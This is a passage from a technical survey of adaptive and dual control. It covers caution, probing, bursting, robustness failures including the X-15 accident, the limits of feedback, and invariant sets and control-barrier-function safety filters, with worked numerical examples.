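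Åström and Wittenmark built their self-tuning regulator on this assumption. At each step, the regulator measures the plant's output and updates its parameter estimates by least squares, choosing the values that would have predicted past outputs with the smallest total squared error. It then computes and applies the action that should bring the next output to its target. According to Åström's slides, the program is about 35 lines long.

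Their 1973 paper contained a surprise. Suppose that b is 1, and that half of each random push on the cart reverses itself one step later:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + uₜ + eₜ₊₁ − 0.5eₜ

The regulator's simple model leaves out the reversal, so its parameter estimates are biased. But if the regulator settles down, it settles on u = −0.5y, which leaves only the latest push as error, with a variance of 1, the lowest any controller can achieve. If an engineer put the true values into the regulator's formula instead, it would give u = −y and a variance of 1.25. The biased estimates do better because their errors compensate for the error in the model.

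Proofs that the regulator settles down came later. A 1980 proof by Graham Goodwin, Peter Ramadge and Peter Caines required the plant to be minimum-phase and the engineer to know its delay, an upper limit on its order and the sign of b, which tells the engineer which way the cart will turn when it steers.

Industry adopted the method before these proofs existed. In 1973, researchers in Lund controlled an ore crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 kilometres away, through a home-made modem and a telephone line, with one measurement every 20 seconds. The crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kilowatts. Engineers later used the method on paper machines and supertankers, and Åström and Kumar report that some adaptive systems for ships and rolling mills have run for more than 30 years. This is good evidence that certainty equivalence works on plants that engineers already understand fairly well, but weaker evidence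 that it works on a plant that could respond in the opposite direction to the one expected.

### Caution and the turn-off phenomenon

Suppose the cart is at y = 1, with m = 0.5 and p = 1. The controller estimates that steering works weakly in the normal direction, but it assigns a 31 per cent probability to b being negative. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores that probability and applies u = −y/m = −2.

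A *cautious* controller takes the uncertainty into account, but looks only one step ahead. The expected squared error after an action u is

E[y′²] = (y + mu)² + pu² + 1

The first term is the error that would remain if b were exactly m. The second comes from not knowing b, and it grows with the square of the action. The third is the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2m(y + mu) + 2pu = 0, so

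u = −my / (m² + p)

which is −0.5/1.25, or −0.4. If p is much smaller than m², this is nearly the same as certainty equivalence.

The action also determines how much the controller learns. A stronger action u makes the effect of b easier to distinguish from the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the variance of b after the action is p′ = p/(1 + u²p).

| Controller | Action | Expected squared error | Variance of b afterwards |
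|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −2 | 5 | 0.2 |

In the short run, certainty equivalence is much worse than doing nothing, but it removes four-fifths of the variance. A cautious controller has the smallest expected error but learns very little.

If b also drifts, for example because the steering wears, a cautious controller can become less and less certain of its value. Suppose the drift adds 0.2 to the variance at every step. The cautious action removes only 0.14, so the variance rises by 0.06. At the same distance from the centre line and with the same estimate, the controller would push more weakly at the next step and learn even less, so the variance would rise further. This is the *turn-off phenomenon*, the subject of Wittenmark's report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). Åström's 1975 survey describes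 control signals that stay at zero for long periods.

Even without drift, a controller can stay off permanently. If m = 0, then u = 0 however far the cart has strayed, and without acting, the controller has nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, the random pushes add up, so a cart that starts at a distance of 1 has an expected squared error of 101 after a hundred steps.

So caution protects a system only where doing little is safe. Suppose the cart's error doubled at every step without steering. The cautious controller would then choose −0.8, and the expected error would still grow from 1 to 1.6. Caution also depends on an accurate value of p. If the controller is wrongly confident about b, the formula gives almost the same bold action as certainty equivalence. Ritschel recommends cautious control for plants with constant or nearly constant parameters and considers it unsuitable for time-varying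 plants in general.

### What a probe costs

The controller can escape the trap by *probing*, which means acting on purpose to reduce its uncertainty. Over two steps, the exact dual solution is simple enough to compute. Take m = 0, with y and p both equal to 1. If the controller does nothing, the expected squared errors are 2 and then 3, a total of 5. The best first action is a push of about 0.44 in either direction, since the controller has no information about the sign of b. The push raises the first expected squared error to 2.19, but it provides some information about that sign, which lowers the second to 2.68, for a total of 4.87.

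This benefit is small because the controller uses the new information only once. Over a longer period, the controller keeps benefiting from the information, while an inactive controller's expected error keeps growing. The example also shows why the optimal policy is awkward to compute and store. When m is close to zero, the best probe has the opposite sign to m, so the policy jumps as m passes through zero. In his slides, Åström points out a jump in his computed solution too.

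Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, tested an approximate dual controller on a similar plant. The controller splits the expected future cost into a term that ignores uncertainty, a caution term that usually rises with the size of the action, and a probing term that falls as the action becomes more informative. They compared it with four other methods in seven settings, with 10,000 simulated runs for each. In the setting where the best estimate of b was zero, the other four methods all took no action at first, and their average cost was 24.10. The dual controller did act at first, and its cost was 18.70. The best possible first action gave a cost of 17.60.

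In the other six settings, however, a cautious method that did not plan to learn did slightly better than the probing controller. The experiment lasted only two periods, so there was little time to use what the first action had revealed. Still, the results suggest that probing matters most where a cautious controller would otherwise stop acting, and that elsewhere a rough approximation of dual control may not be worth the effort. The approximation was also slow, taking about 45 seconds to solve a 20-period problem with six unknown parameters on a Univac 1108, a large computer of the time.

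Simpler remedies usually start from the cautious controller and add some probing to it, as Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, explains. Ritschel's lecture covers several of them:

- **A minimum action.** If every push must have a size of at least 1, the cautious −0.4 becomes −1. The variance of b then falls to 0.5, but the expected squared error is 2.25, which is worse than doing nothing.
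- **An extra term in the cost.** The controller minimises E[y′²] + ρp′, where the weight ρ sets the value of a sharper belief. The choice of weight matters a great deal. In the example with m = 0, the controller never probes if ρ is 1 or less. It pushes by 0.64 if ρ is 2, and by 1 if ρ is 4.
- **Added noise.** The controller adds a small random signal to its actions. This is easy to do, but the cost continues after the controller has learned everything it needs. If b is 0.5, a random push of 0.4 in either direction adds 0.04 to the average squared error for as long as it continues.

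All three need a setting that the exact solution would determine automatically. They also keep the signals varied. Without that variety, adaptive controllers can go wrong in other ways, which the next section covers.

### Bonuses and budgets in reinforcement learning

Much of mainstream reinforcement learning explores in the same way as the second remedy. An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for actions that the learner has rarely tried or whose results it can't yet predict. In the first section's example, a cart that fell on its first crossing of the ledge would never go back. A bonus that keeps growing while the ledge goes untried would eventually send it back. But a bonus rewards gaining any information, even if it couldn't change what the learner does, and the cart could fall again while gaining it.

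*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* is a related method. The learner considers every parameter value consistent with its data and acts as if the most favourable one were true. This can still lead to cautious actions. In the steering example, a range of two standard deviations around m = 0.5 runs from −1.5 to 2.5. If steering takes any effort, the most favourable value is 2.5, because the cart then needs the least steering. The optimistic controller therefore pushes by about −0.4, the same as the cautious one. A pessimistic controller, which prepares for the worst value in the range, would not push at all, because any push might make things worse. It would then learn nothing, so it would stay off permanently.

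Theoretical results for certainty equivalence are better than one might expect from the table above. Matni and colleagues review results for linear plants with quadratic costs. In this setting, regret under optimism grows at the best possible rate, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, but optimism requires a difficult computation at each stage. Certainty equivalence achieves the same rate without that computation if the initial estimates are accurate enough, which they probably are not with m = 0.5 and p = 1.

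*Conservative exploration* lets the learner experiment only while its total reward stays at least a set fraction of what a known policy would have earned. The cart earns 8 per trip along the corridor, so a limit of 90 per cent requires an average of 7.2. After nine trips along the corridor, the cart can try the ledge once, because its average will still be 7.2 if it falls and earns nothing. The rule limits the loss of reward but does not protect the cart from falling.

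Reinforcement learning can also help compute dual control itself. Matni and colleagues trace the field's approximation methods partly to attempts to get around the curse of dimensionality. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) used one of these methods to train a small neural network on the steering problem with a b that changes over time. The resulting controller performed much better than the certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers. It needed no hand-chosen bonus because the network approximated the value of the hyperstate, which already includes the value of information.

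### Dual control with learned models

Much current work separates learning from control. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) focuses on offline learning, in which engineers collect data and train a model before the controller starts work. Some of these models, such as Gaussian processes, give a margin of error with each prediction, and the controller can keep further from its limits where the margin is wide. This is a modern form of caution, and it too depends on accurate margins. Schoellig and colleagues warn that one of the simpler methods gives overconfident predictions if its equations have the wrong form. Their comparison lists no built-in guarantee of stability or safety for model-free reinforcement learning. Offline learning also doesn't settle how to collect the data safely.

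For systems that must learn while operating, researchers are still looking for a compromise between exact dual control and methods that seek out uncertainty regardless of the task. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), which is about learning the part of a plant's behaviour that an existing model gets wrong, describes a practical gap between the two. Methods of the second kind can spend effort on learning that helps little with the task, such as how a racing car handles at walking pace, just because the model is uncertain there.

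Kjellqvist (2024) also revisited Feldbaum's problem of the missing sign, but without using probabilities. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* studies an integrator whose sensor shows the size of a quantity but not its sign, as can happen when aligning an antenna. The controller uses a fixed strength, computed in advance, and learns, forgets and relearns only the direction. This policy isn't optimal, but it guarantees that the system's response stays in proportion to the disturbances, even in the worst case.

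The most explicit treatment of safety comes from the University of Michigan. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026), Naveed, Singh and colleagues extend a method first presented in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025). They object to weighted exploration terms because the results depend on the weight and the term may keep rewarding information that no longer helps the mission. They also argue that reinforcement-learning methods that mix optimism and pessimism have no principled way to decide when to explore.

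Their planner makes exploration a separate decision. Each time it replans, it generates several informative manoeuvres, each paired with a backup plan that continues the mission without exploring. It discards pairs it can't verify as safe, then those that would exceed the mission's cost budget. It then chooses the remaining manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty the most. If no pairs remain, it follows the plan it has already verified.

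The planner represents its uncertainty about each unknown parameter as a range. Every measurement rules out the values that would have required a disturbance larger than a known limit. This limit gives the same kind of inequalities as in Yakubovich's method, but the planner tracks the whole range instead of a single setting. Larger actions narrow the range faster here too. If the noise in the steering example could never exceed 1, one push of 0.4 would narrow b to a range at most 5 wide, and one push of 2 to a range at most 1 wide.

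Naveed and colleagues apply the stricter version to a quadrotor drone with unknown air resistance. A manoeuvre must be safe for every parameter value still in the range and every disturbance within the known limit. For a racing car with unknown tyre grip, they instead test random samples from the range and require a high probability of safety. Both versions assume that disturbances stay within the limit, the sensors measure the full state exactly, and the unknown parameters don't change during the mission. The guarantee would no longer apply if rain reduced the tyres' grip halfway through a race.

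## When does adaptation itself become the danger?

A controller with fixed settings fails if the system it controls changes too much. A controller that adjusts its own settings can also fail because those adjustments can make a stable system unstable. Adaptive control engineers ran into this problem almost as soon as the field began, and much of their later theory explains when it happens.

### The MIT rule and its repair

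Philip Whitaker and colleagues at MIT designed an adaptive autopilot in 1958 around a *reference model*, a simulation of how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot. The controller measures the error e between the real response and the simulated one, and adjusts its setting θ to reduce the squared error:

dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

Here γ is the speed of adaptation. This *MIT rule* is gradient descent run while the aircraft flies. Gradient descent assumes that the error depends only on the present θ, but an aircraft takes time to respond, so the error also depends on earlier values. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that the rule can cause instability, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters is long enough.

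Suppose the right setting is 1 and the pilot's command is r. The error then follows

e″ + e′ + e = (θ − 1)r

where e′ is the rate of change of e, and e″ is the rate of change of e′. For a steady command, ∂e/∂θ settles at r, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γre. Together, these two equations are stable only if γr² is less than 1. With γ = 0.1, a command of 3 is safe, but a command of 4 sets off oscillations that keep growing. Flight tests with gentle commands would give no warning of this.

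The repair was to choose a Lyapunov function first and then derive a rule that makes it fall. Shackcloth and Butchart in 1965 and Parks in 1966 were among the first to work this way. For the example, a suitable function is

V = ½e′² + ½ee′ + ¾e² + (θ − 1)²/2γ

If the controller uses dθ/dt = −γr(e′ + ½e), V falls at a rate of ½(e² + e′²) for any command and any adaptation rate. The added e′ term gives the error's rate of change, which makes up for the lag. In a simpler example, Åström derives a Lyapunov rule that is the MIT rule without two filters that had added lag.

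V stops falling when the error reaches zero, even if θ is still wrong. The proof therefore guarantees that the aircraft will follow its reference model, but not that the controller will learn the right setting.

### Persistent excitation and bursting

With two unknown parameters, a controller can perform perfectly and still be wrong about both. Suppose a cart's distance y from its centre line follows

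yₜ₊₁ = ayₜ + buₜ + a random push

where u is the steering and, unknown to the controller, a and b are both 1. The best policy is u = −y. But as long as the cart steers this way, its data reveal only the difference a − b. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 fit as well as 1 and 1, and so does every other equal pair. Åström gives the general form: if u = −ky, the estimates a + αk and b + α fit equally well for any α. These pairs form a line, and more data of the same kind can't show where on the line the truth lies.

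*Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules this out. Write φ for the pair (y, u). There must be a window length T and a positive number c such that, in every window of T steps and for every direction v of length 1,

Σ (v·φ)² ≥ c

When u = −y, the sum is zero in the direction of the line, so the condition fails. A steady command provides enough variety to identify one parameter, a single sine wave enough for two, and white noise for any number. Good control tends to remove this variety, so here the controller stops learning because it is performing well, unlike in the turn-off phenomenon, where it stops because it acts too weakly.

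This can end in a *burst*. Many adaptive controllers gradually discount old data to follow a changing plant. If each step reduces the weight of older data by 1 per cent, data from 500 steps ago keep less than 1 per cent of their original weight. The evidence that separated a from b fades, and random pushes can then move the estimates along the line.

The cart's performance doesn't reveal this at first. The controller steers by u = −(â/b̂)y, where the hats mark estimates, so estimates of 0.05 and 0.05 give the same steering as 1 and 1. Suppose noise then lowers the estimate of b by 0.04. With estimates of 1 and 1, the steering becomes about −1.04y, and only 4 per cent of the cart's error remains after each step. With 0.05 and 0.05, it becomes −5y, and the error quadruples at each step. The large errors provide the missing information, so the controller finds good estimates again and the cart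 settles until the next burst.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, describes a burst that can occur in a wide class of estimation methods when excitation is insufficient, and derives a limit on how well such methods can perform in the worst case. A long record of quiet operation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because quiet operation lets the estimates drift.

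### Small disturbances and missing dynamics

By 1980 several adaptive controllers had stability proofs, but all of the proofs relied on assumptions about the plant's structure. The earliest work Annaswamy and Fradkov list on controllers that tolerate violations of such assumptions is by Bo Egardt in Sweden, in 1979. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues then made the problem hard to ignore. They analysed a wide range of existing algorithms, including Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator and the controller that Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines had proved stable.

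They started from two facts about real machines. Every plant has fast dynamics that its model leaves out, such as a motor's lag, and no plant is free of disturbances, such as the hum of the mains electricity supply. A cart on a sloping floor shows how the two can combine. Its error grows unless it steers, and the controller steers harder the longer an error lasts:

y′ = y + u, u = −θy, θ′ = y²

In theory, this is safe. The function V = ½y² + ½(θ − 2)² always falls at the rate y², and the cart is stable for any θ above 1.

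If the sensor picks up a hum of amplitude 0.1, the measured y² averages 0.005 even when the cart stays on its line. Since a square is never negative, θ keeps rising by about 18 an hour. If the steering motor also has two lags of a tenth of a second each, which the engineer left out, the cart is stable only when θ is between 1 and 16.2. Starting from 2, θ passes the upper limit after about 47 minutes. The cart then begins to oscillate, which increases y² and makes θ rise faster. Unlike a burst, this failure doesn't correct itself. Either the hum or the lags alone would have done little harm.

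Rohrs and colleagues proved more generally that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain. If the error and another signal in the controller contain sine waves of the same frequency, their product can have a constant part, which the controller adds up without limit. Either a sine-wave command at certain frequencies or a lasting disturbance at any frequency, even a constant one, can start this process. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

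That conclusion was too broad, because adaptive systems have since run for decades on ships and in rolling mills. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the result as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and treats it as one of several failures that theory could explain and remedy. But the result established that a correct stability proof can give little protection if the real plant differs even slightly from the one in the proof.

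### Four repairs

One remedy is to keep the commands persistently exciting, so that useful information outweighs the disturbances. The other remedies change the adaptation rule, and the cart on the sloping floor can illustrate what each one does.

A **dead zone** stops adaptation while the error is small. If the controller changes θ only when the measured error exceeds 0.15, the hum of 0.1 no longer changes it. The dead zone is similar to Yakubovich's tolerance and also depends on a known limit on the disturbance. If the hum grows to 0.2, θ starts rising again.

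**Projection** keeps the parameters inside a set the engineer chooses in advance. With θ confined between 2 and 10, the hum can push it no higher than 10, and the cart stays stable. The set has to contain a good setting and exclude the dangerous ones. An upper limit of 20 would be useless here, but an engineer who didn't know about the motor's lags would have no reason to avoid that limit.

**Leakage** pulls the parameter back towards a fixed value, often zero. If the rule becomes θ′ = y² − 0.001θ, the hum holds θ at about 5, which is safe. But if someone fixes the sensor and the hum disappears, θ falls from 5 to below 1 in about 27 minutes. The cart then starts to leave its line, and only the growing error pushes θ back up. So leakage prevents endless drift but can itself cause bursts. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* cites research on bursting in systems with leakage.

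**Normalisation** slows adaptation when the signals are large. In the aircraft example, dividing the MIT rule by 1 + r² replaces γr² with γr²/(1 + r²). With γ = 0.1, the result is always below 0.1, so a steady command of any size is safe. But normalisation does almost nothing about the hum, because the hum is small.

The four repairs address different failures, so a designer may need more than one. Dead zones and projection also depend on prior knowledge, which the controller can't safely acquire by itself while learning.

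### The X-15 accident

None of these repairs existed on 15 November 1967, when an X-15 rocket plane crashed and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The system, Honeywell's MH-96, was designed to keep its gain (the strength of its response to an error) as high as it could without making the aircraft oscillate, instead of using the MIT rule.

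According to a NASA timeline, Adams reported at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. At 10:34:30, after three revolutions, the aircraft came out of the spin and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 adaptive system began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The limit cycle therefore can't have caused the spin, but it came when Adams needed control to pull out of the dive. Åström attributes the failure to logic that didn't change the gain fast enough.

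The accident board's recommendations suggest that its main concern was the pilot's disorientation. As Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports, the board asked for a heading indicator in the control room and for medical screening of future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. The adaptive system otherwise had a good record. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* covers flights up to 354,200 feet, although before the first flight engineers had met problems with structural resonance and actuator speed limits, the kinds of dynamics that simple models leave out.

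In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. They also used theory developed since the crash to design a replacement controller with a stability proof.

### How much uncertainty can any feedback handle?

The repairs make particular controllers safer. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked what no controller could do, however clever. Working in Beijing, they studied the system

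yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁

where y is the output, u the action, and w a disturbance that stays within some unknown limit. The function f is completely unknown. A feedback law may choose each action in any way at all, as long as it uses only the outputs so far. If f were known, u = −f(y) would cancel it, however steep it was.

Their measure of the uncertainty is

‖f‖ = lim (α→∞) sup |f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α)

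where sup means the largest value over all pairs x and y. This is roughly the steepest slope of f over long distances. Because of α, sudden jumps of limited size don't count, and every bounded function has a measure of zero. Let F(L) be the set of all functions with ‖f‖ ≤ L. The theorem has two halves:

- If L < 3/2 + √2, which is about 2.91, there is a feedback law that keeps the outputs and actions bounded for every f in F(L) and every starting point.
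- If L ≥ 3/2 + √2, then for every feedback law and every starting point, there is some f in F(L) that makes the outputs unbounded.

The law that proves the first half is simple. It finds the earlier output nearest to the present one, estimates that f will have the same effect as it did there, and cancels that effect. It then steers the output toward the midpoint of all outputs so far, or toward the desired target if the nearest earlier output is close enough for the estimate to be reliable.

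To see why this works, leave out the disturbance and let Rₜ be the width of the interval that the outputs have covered by time t. If the latest output widened the interval by Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁, the nearest earlier output is that far away, so the estimate of f is wrong by at most about L(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁). The next output misses the midpoint by no more than this. Half the interval already lies on either side of the midpoint, so only the rest of the miss can widen it:

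Rₜ₊₁ ≤ L(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁) + ½Rₜ

If L = 2 and the first two widths are 1 and 2, the next two can be at most 3 and 3.5. The formula then gives 2.75, which is less than the width already covered, so the next output can't leave the interval. If L = 3, the formula allows 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. Li and Shi (2017) use the same inequality in *Feedback Capacity over Networks* to derive the exact limit. For the width to keep growing by a factor ξ, L must be at least (ξ² − ξ/2)/(ξ − 1), whose minimum for ξ > 1 is 3/2 + √2.

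The second half of the proof shows that, for any controller, some f makes the widths grow at least as fast as the formula. Suppose an output lands a distance d outside the interval covered so far. The controller must act before it learns the value of f there, which could be up to Ld above or below the value at the nearest end. These two extremes are 2Ld apart, so whatever the controller does, one of them sends the next output at least Ld from the midpoint. Choosing that extreme every time produces the required growth, and joining the chosen values with straight lines gives a single function f.

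This f is a worst case, built to defeat one particular controller. The theorem shows that no controller can guarantee stability for every plant with a slope of 3, though individual plants with that slope may still be controllable. The first half of the theorem doesn't guarantee safety, because a bounded output can still be large enough to do damage.

Prior knowledge raises the limit. If the controller knows that f is symmetric, so that seeing f(x) also reveals f(−x), the critical value of L is 4. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys a case where the engineer knows the shape of f and only one multiplier is unknown. With random noise, feedback can then stabilise the plant if f grows like any power of y below the fourth, but not if it grows like the fourth power. Acting more often also helps. For a continuous plant with slope L and a controller that acts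 every h seconds, a stabilising law exists if Lh is below about 1.39, and none exists if Lh is above 7.53.

The limit becomes much stricter when the output consists of many numbers that affect one another. Liu (2026) proved in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* that a critical slope exists in every dimension and falls towards 1 as the dimension grows. It is below 1.141 for 100 dimensions and below 1.02 for 1,000. For a worst-case guarantee, a learner that controls a large system therefore needs some prior knowledge of the system's structure as well as feedback, unless the unknown part of the system barely amplifies differences.

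### Systems that keep learning after deployment

Researchers have begun to apply these lessons to neural networks that keep learning while in use. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that a network's weights can drift indefinitely while its tracking error stays bounded. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) compares learning to a descent into a valley. Once the parameters reach the valley floor, the tracking error disappears and learning stops, even if the parameters are wrong. The parameters go on to reach the right values only if the inputs keep changing direction enough to cover the whole parameter space.

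So good recent performance doesn't show that a deployed learner is still safe. The cart with both estimates at 0.05 would pass any test of its recent performance. A monitor would also have to track the parameters, or test the system on inputs it hasn't received recently.

*Physics-based Online Adaptive Koopman Model Predictive Attitude Control for Combined Spacecraft* (2026) has the more modest aim of finding a model accurate enough for the present manoeuvre, not the exact parameters. When the spacecraft settles and its signals vary little, the learned corrections weaken and the controller returns towards its original model. This resembles leakage, but towards a setting that engineers chose in advance instead of zero. In the example of the cart on the sloping floor, leakage towards 2 would hold θ at 2 without the hum and at about 7 with it, and both values are safe. Annaswamy and Fradkov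 compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large or unusual parameter values during training.

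## How can a learner be kept out of states from which it cannot recover?

Even bounded errors can put a system in a state from which it cannot recover. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. A rule that forbids only crashes would still allow the car to be 30 metres from the wall at that speed, although a crash is then unavoidable. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

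Trial and error works badly for this kind of danger. The mistake was to keep going when the car was 40 metres from the wall, but the learner is penalised only when the car hits the wall, and by then no action can help. A real car may be too damaged to try again. The learner therefore needs to know in advance which of the allowed states are also recoverable. For this car, they are the states in which the gap d to the wall is at least v²/10.

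### Nagumo's condition

A set of states is *invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at the Imperial University of Osaka, worked out when a set has this property in a paper he presented in May 1942 and published in German in a Japanese journal. Two Boeing engineers, Menner and Lavretsky (2024), published an English version as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

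The idea is that a system can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to check the direction of motion there. Describe the set by a function h that is zero on the boundary, positive inside and negative outside, and write h′ for its rate of change as the system moves. The set is invariant if

h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

For the recoverable states of the car, h = d − v²/10. Under full braking, d shrinks at the rate v, and v shrinks at the rate 5, so h′ = −v + (2v/10) × 5 = 0. The condition holds, and a car that brakes fully never leaves the set. For the allowed states, h = d. At the wall its rate of change is −v, which is negative for any moving car, so the condition fails. As with a Lyapunov function, this check doesn't require calculating the car's path.

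Nagumo's own version also covers sets with corners and other irregular boundaries. For every state x₀ in the set and every tolerance ε, however small, there must be another state x₁ in the set, at a time t₁ less than ε later, such that

|(x₁ − x₀)/(t₁ − t₀) − f(t₀, x₀)| < ε

where f gives the system's velocity. In other words, moving at almost exactly the system's own velocity for a very short time must be possible without leaving the set.

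This condition guarantees only that at least one solution of the equations stays in the set. For example, the equation x′ = 2√|x| satisfies the condition for the set x ≤ 0, because the velocity is zero at the boundary. One solution starting at 0 stays there forever, but another, x = t², leaves the set immediately. Nagumo added a further condition, which limits how steeply f can change near the set, to guarantee that every solution stays. The simpler version with h also requires that h not be flat at the boundary. If the same set is described by h = −x³, then h′ is zero at the boundary whatever the velocity, so even a system that moves straight out of the set satisfies the condition.

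Other mathematicians later rediscovered the theorem without knowing of Nagumo. Eftekharinasab and Horidko (2024), in *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem*, mention early results by Bouligand from 1932, credit Nagumo with the first necessary and sufficient conditions, and describe the work of Bony and Brezis around 1970 as independent rediscoveries. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give the same account in *Control Barrier Functions*. Bony was working on a different problem, concerning a class of partial differential equations. *Flow-invariant sets* adds Crandall, Hartman and Yorke to those who worked on such sets independently, which doesn't imply that each of them proved the same theorem. The literature was large by the end of the century, and Blanchini's 1999 survey, *Set invariance in control*, cited 178 works.

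### Stable bridges and viability kernels

Nagumo's equation describes a system whose controller is already fixed. If the driver can still choose how hard to brake, the question is whether any choice keeps the car in the set. Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin, in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, studied a harder problem in their 1974 book on positional differential games, in which an opponent also acts on the system. The driver has to respond to the system's current state without knowing what the opponent will do next.

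A *stable bridge* is a set of times and states in which the driver can always respond to the opponent so that the system stays in the set until it reaches a target. In the car example, the target is to stand still before the wall, and the opponent could be a tailwind that accelerates the car by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the car slows by only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The states with d ≥ v²/8 form a stable bridge. At that speed, a car 45 metres from the wall could stop on a calm day, but it is not on the bridge, because a strong enough wind would push it into the wall.

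Krasovskii and Subbotin proved that, under a condition on how the two players' actions enter the equations, from every starting position either the driver has a strategy that guarantees reaching the target or the opponent has one that guarantees preventing it. The largest stable bridge separates the two kinds of starting position. As with Yakubovich's limit on noise, the designer needs to know only how strong the wind can be, not how often it blows.

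In Paris, Jean-Pierre Aubin developed *viability theory*, in which a system must satisfy its constraints forever and may have no target to reach. The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some choice of actions keeps the system within its constraints forever. A system outside the kernel may not have violated a constraint yet, but it will within a finite time, whatever it does. Chinese groups working on automated driving learn a similar set, called the feasible region, from data.

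A computer can find the kernel by elimination. Suppose that a simplified car's speed is a whole number of cells per step, and that at each step the car can change its speed by at most one before it moves. At speed 4 it can slow to 3, then 2, then 1, so it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 free cells. The computer doesn't need to know this formula. It starts with all allowed states and removes those from which every action leads out of the set:

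1. The first round removes gaps of 0, 1 and 2 at speed 4, because the car must move at least three cells.
2. The second round removes gaps of 3 and 4. These lead at best to speed 3 with a gap of 0 or 1, and the first round removed both of those states.
3. The third round removes a gap of 5, by the same reasoning.

A gap of 6 remains after every later round. The same procedure works when there is an opponent if the computer also removes any state from which the opponent can force the car out.

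Aubin extended Nagumo's theorem rather than rediscovering it again. Ames and colleagues describe his work as the step from systems without a controller to systems with one. Their history of the subject doesn't mention stable bridges. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, trace much of the later engineering work to papers on dynamic games from the early 1970s. They write that engineers then abandoned the methods because the computers of the time couldn't handle them. The Soviet and French ideas are clearly similar, but this doesn't show whether either school borrowed from the other.

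### From a boundary test to a safety filter

The next step came from people who wanted to check that computer-controlled systems were safe. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced *barrier certificates*, functions that separate a system's starting states from its unsafe ones. Ames and colleagues write that this work again seemed to discover Nagumo's theorem independently. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), from Stuttgart, then added a controller in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, which they presented at an IFAC symposium in Pretoria. In the notation used here, their condition is that some action u always exists with

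h′(x, u) ≥ 0

This guarantees safety, but it is much stricter than necessary if the controller enforces it everywhere. For the car, h′ = −v(1 + u/5), where u is the acceleration. While the car is moving, h′ is non-negative only if the car brakes at the full 5 m/s², even when the wall is a kilometre away.

The modern version relaxes the condition inside the set. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced its first form in 2014, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, and Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) refined it in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. With a positive constant α, it requires an action with

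h′(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

The car may now approach the boundary, but it must do so more slowly as it gets closer. If α is 0.5 per second, h can lose at most half its value every 1.4 seconds, so it never reaches zero. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that Aubin had already used the case α = 1, although their version grew out of work on Lyapunov functions for controllers.

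A *safety filter* uses this condition to check a learner's actions. The learner requests an action u_L, and the filter applies the permitted action closest to it:

minimise |u − u_L|² subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

For the car, the condition becomes u ≤ 5αh/v − 5. At 20 m/s, with α = 0.5, a learner that requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² gets these results:

| Gap to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Applied acceleration |
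|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 30 m | −10 | −6.25 | beyond the brakes |

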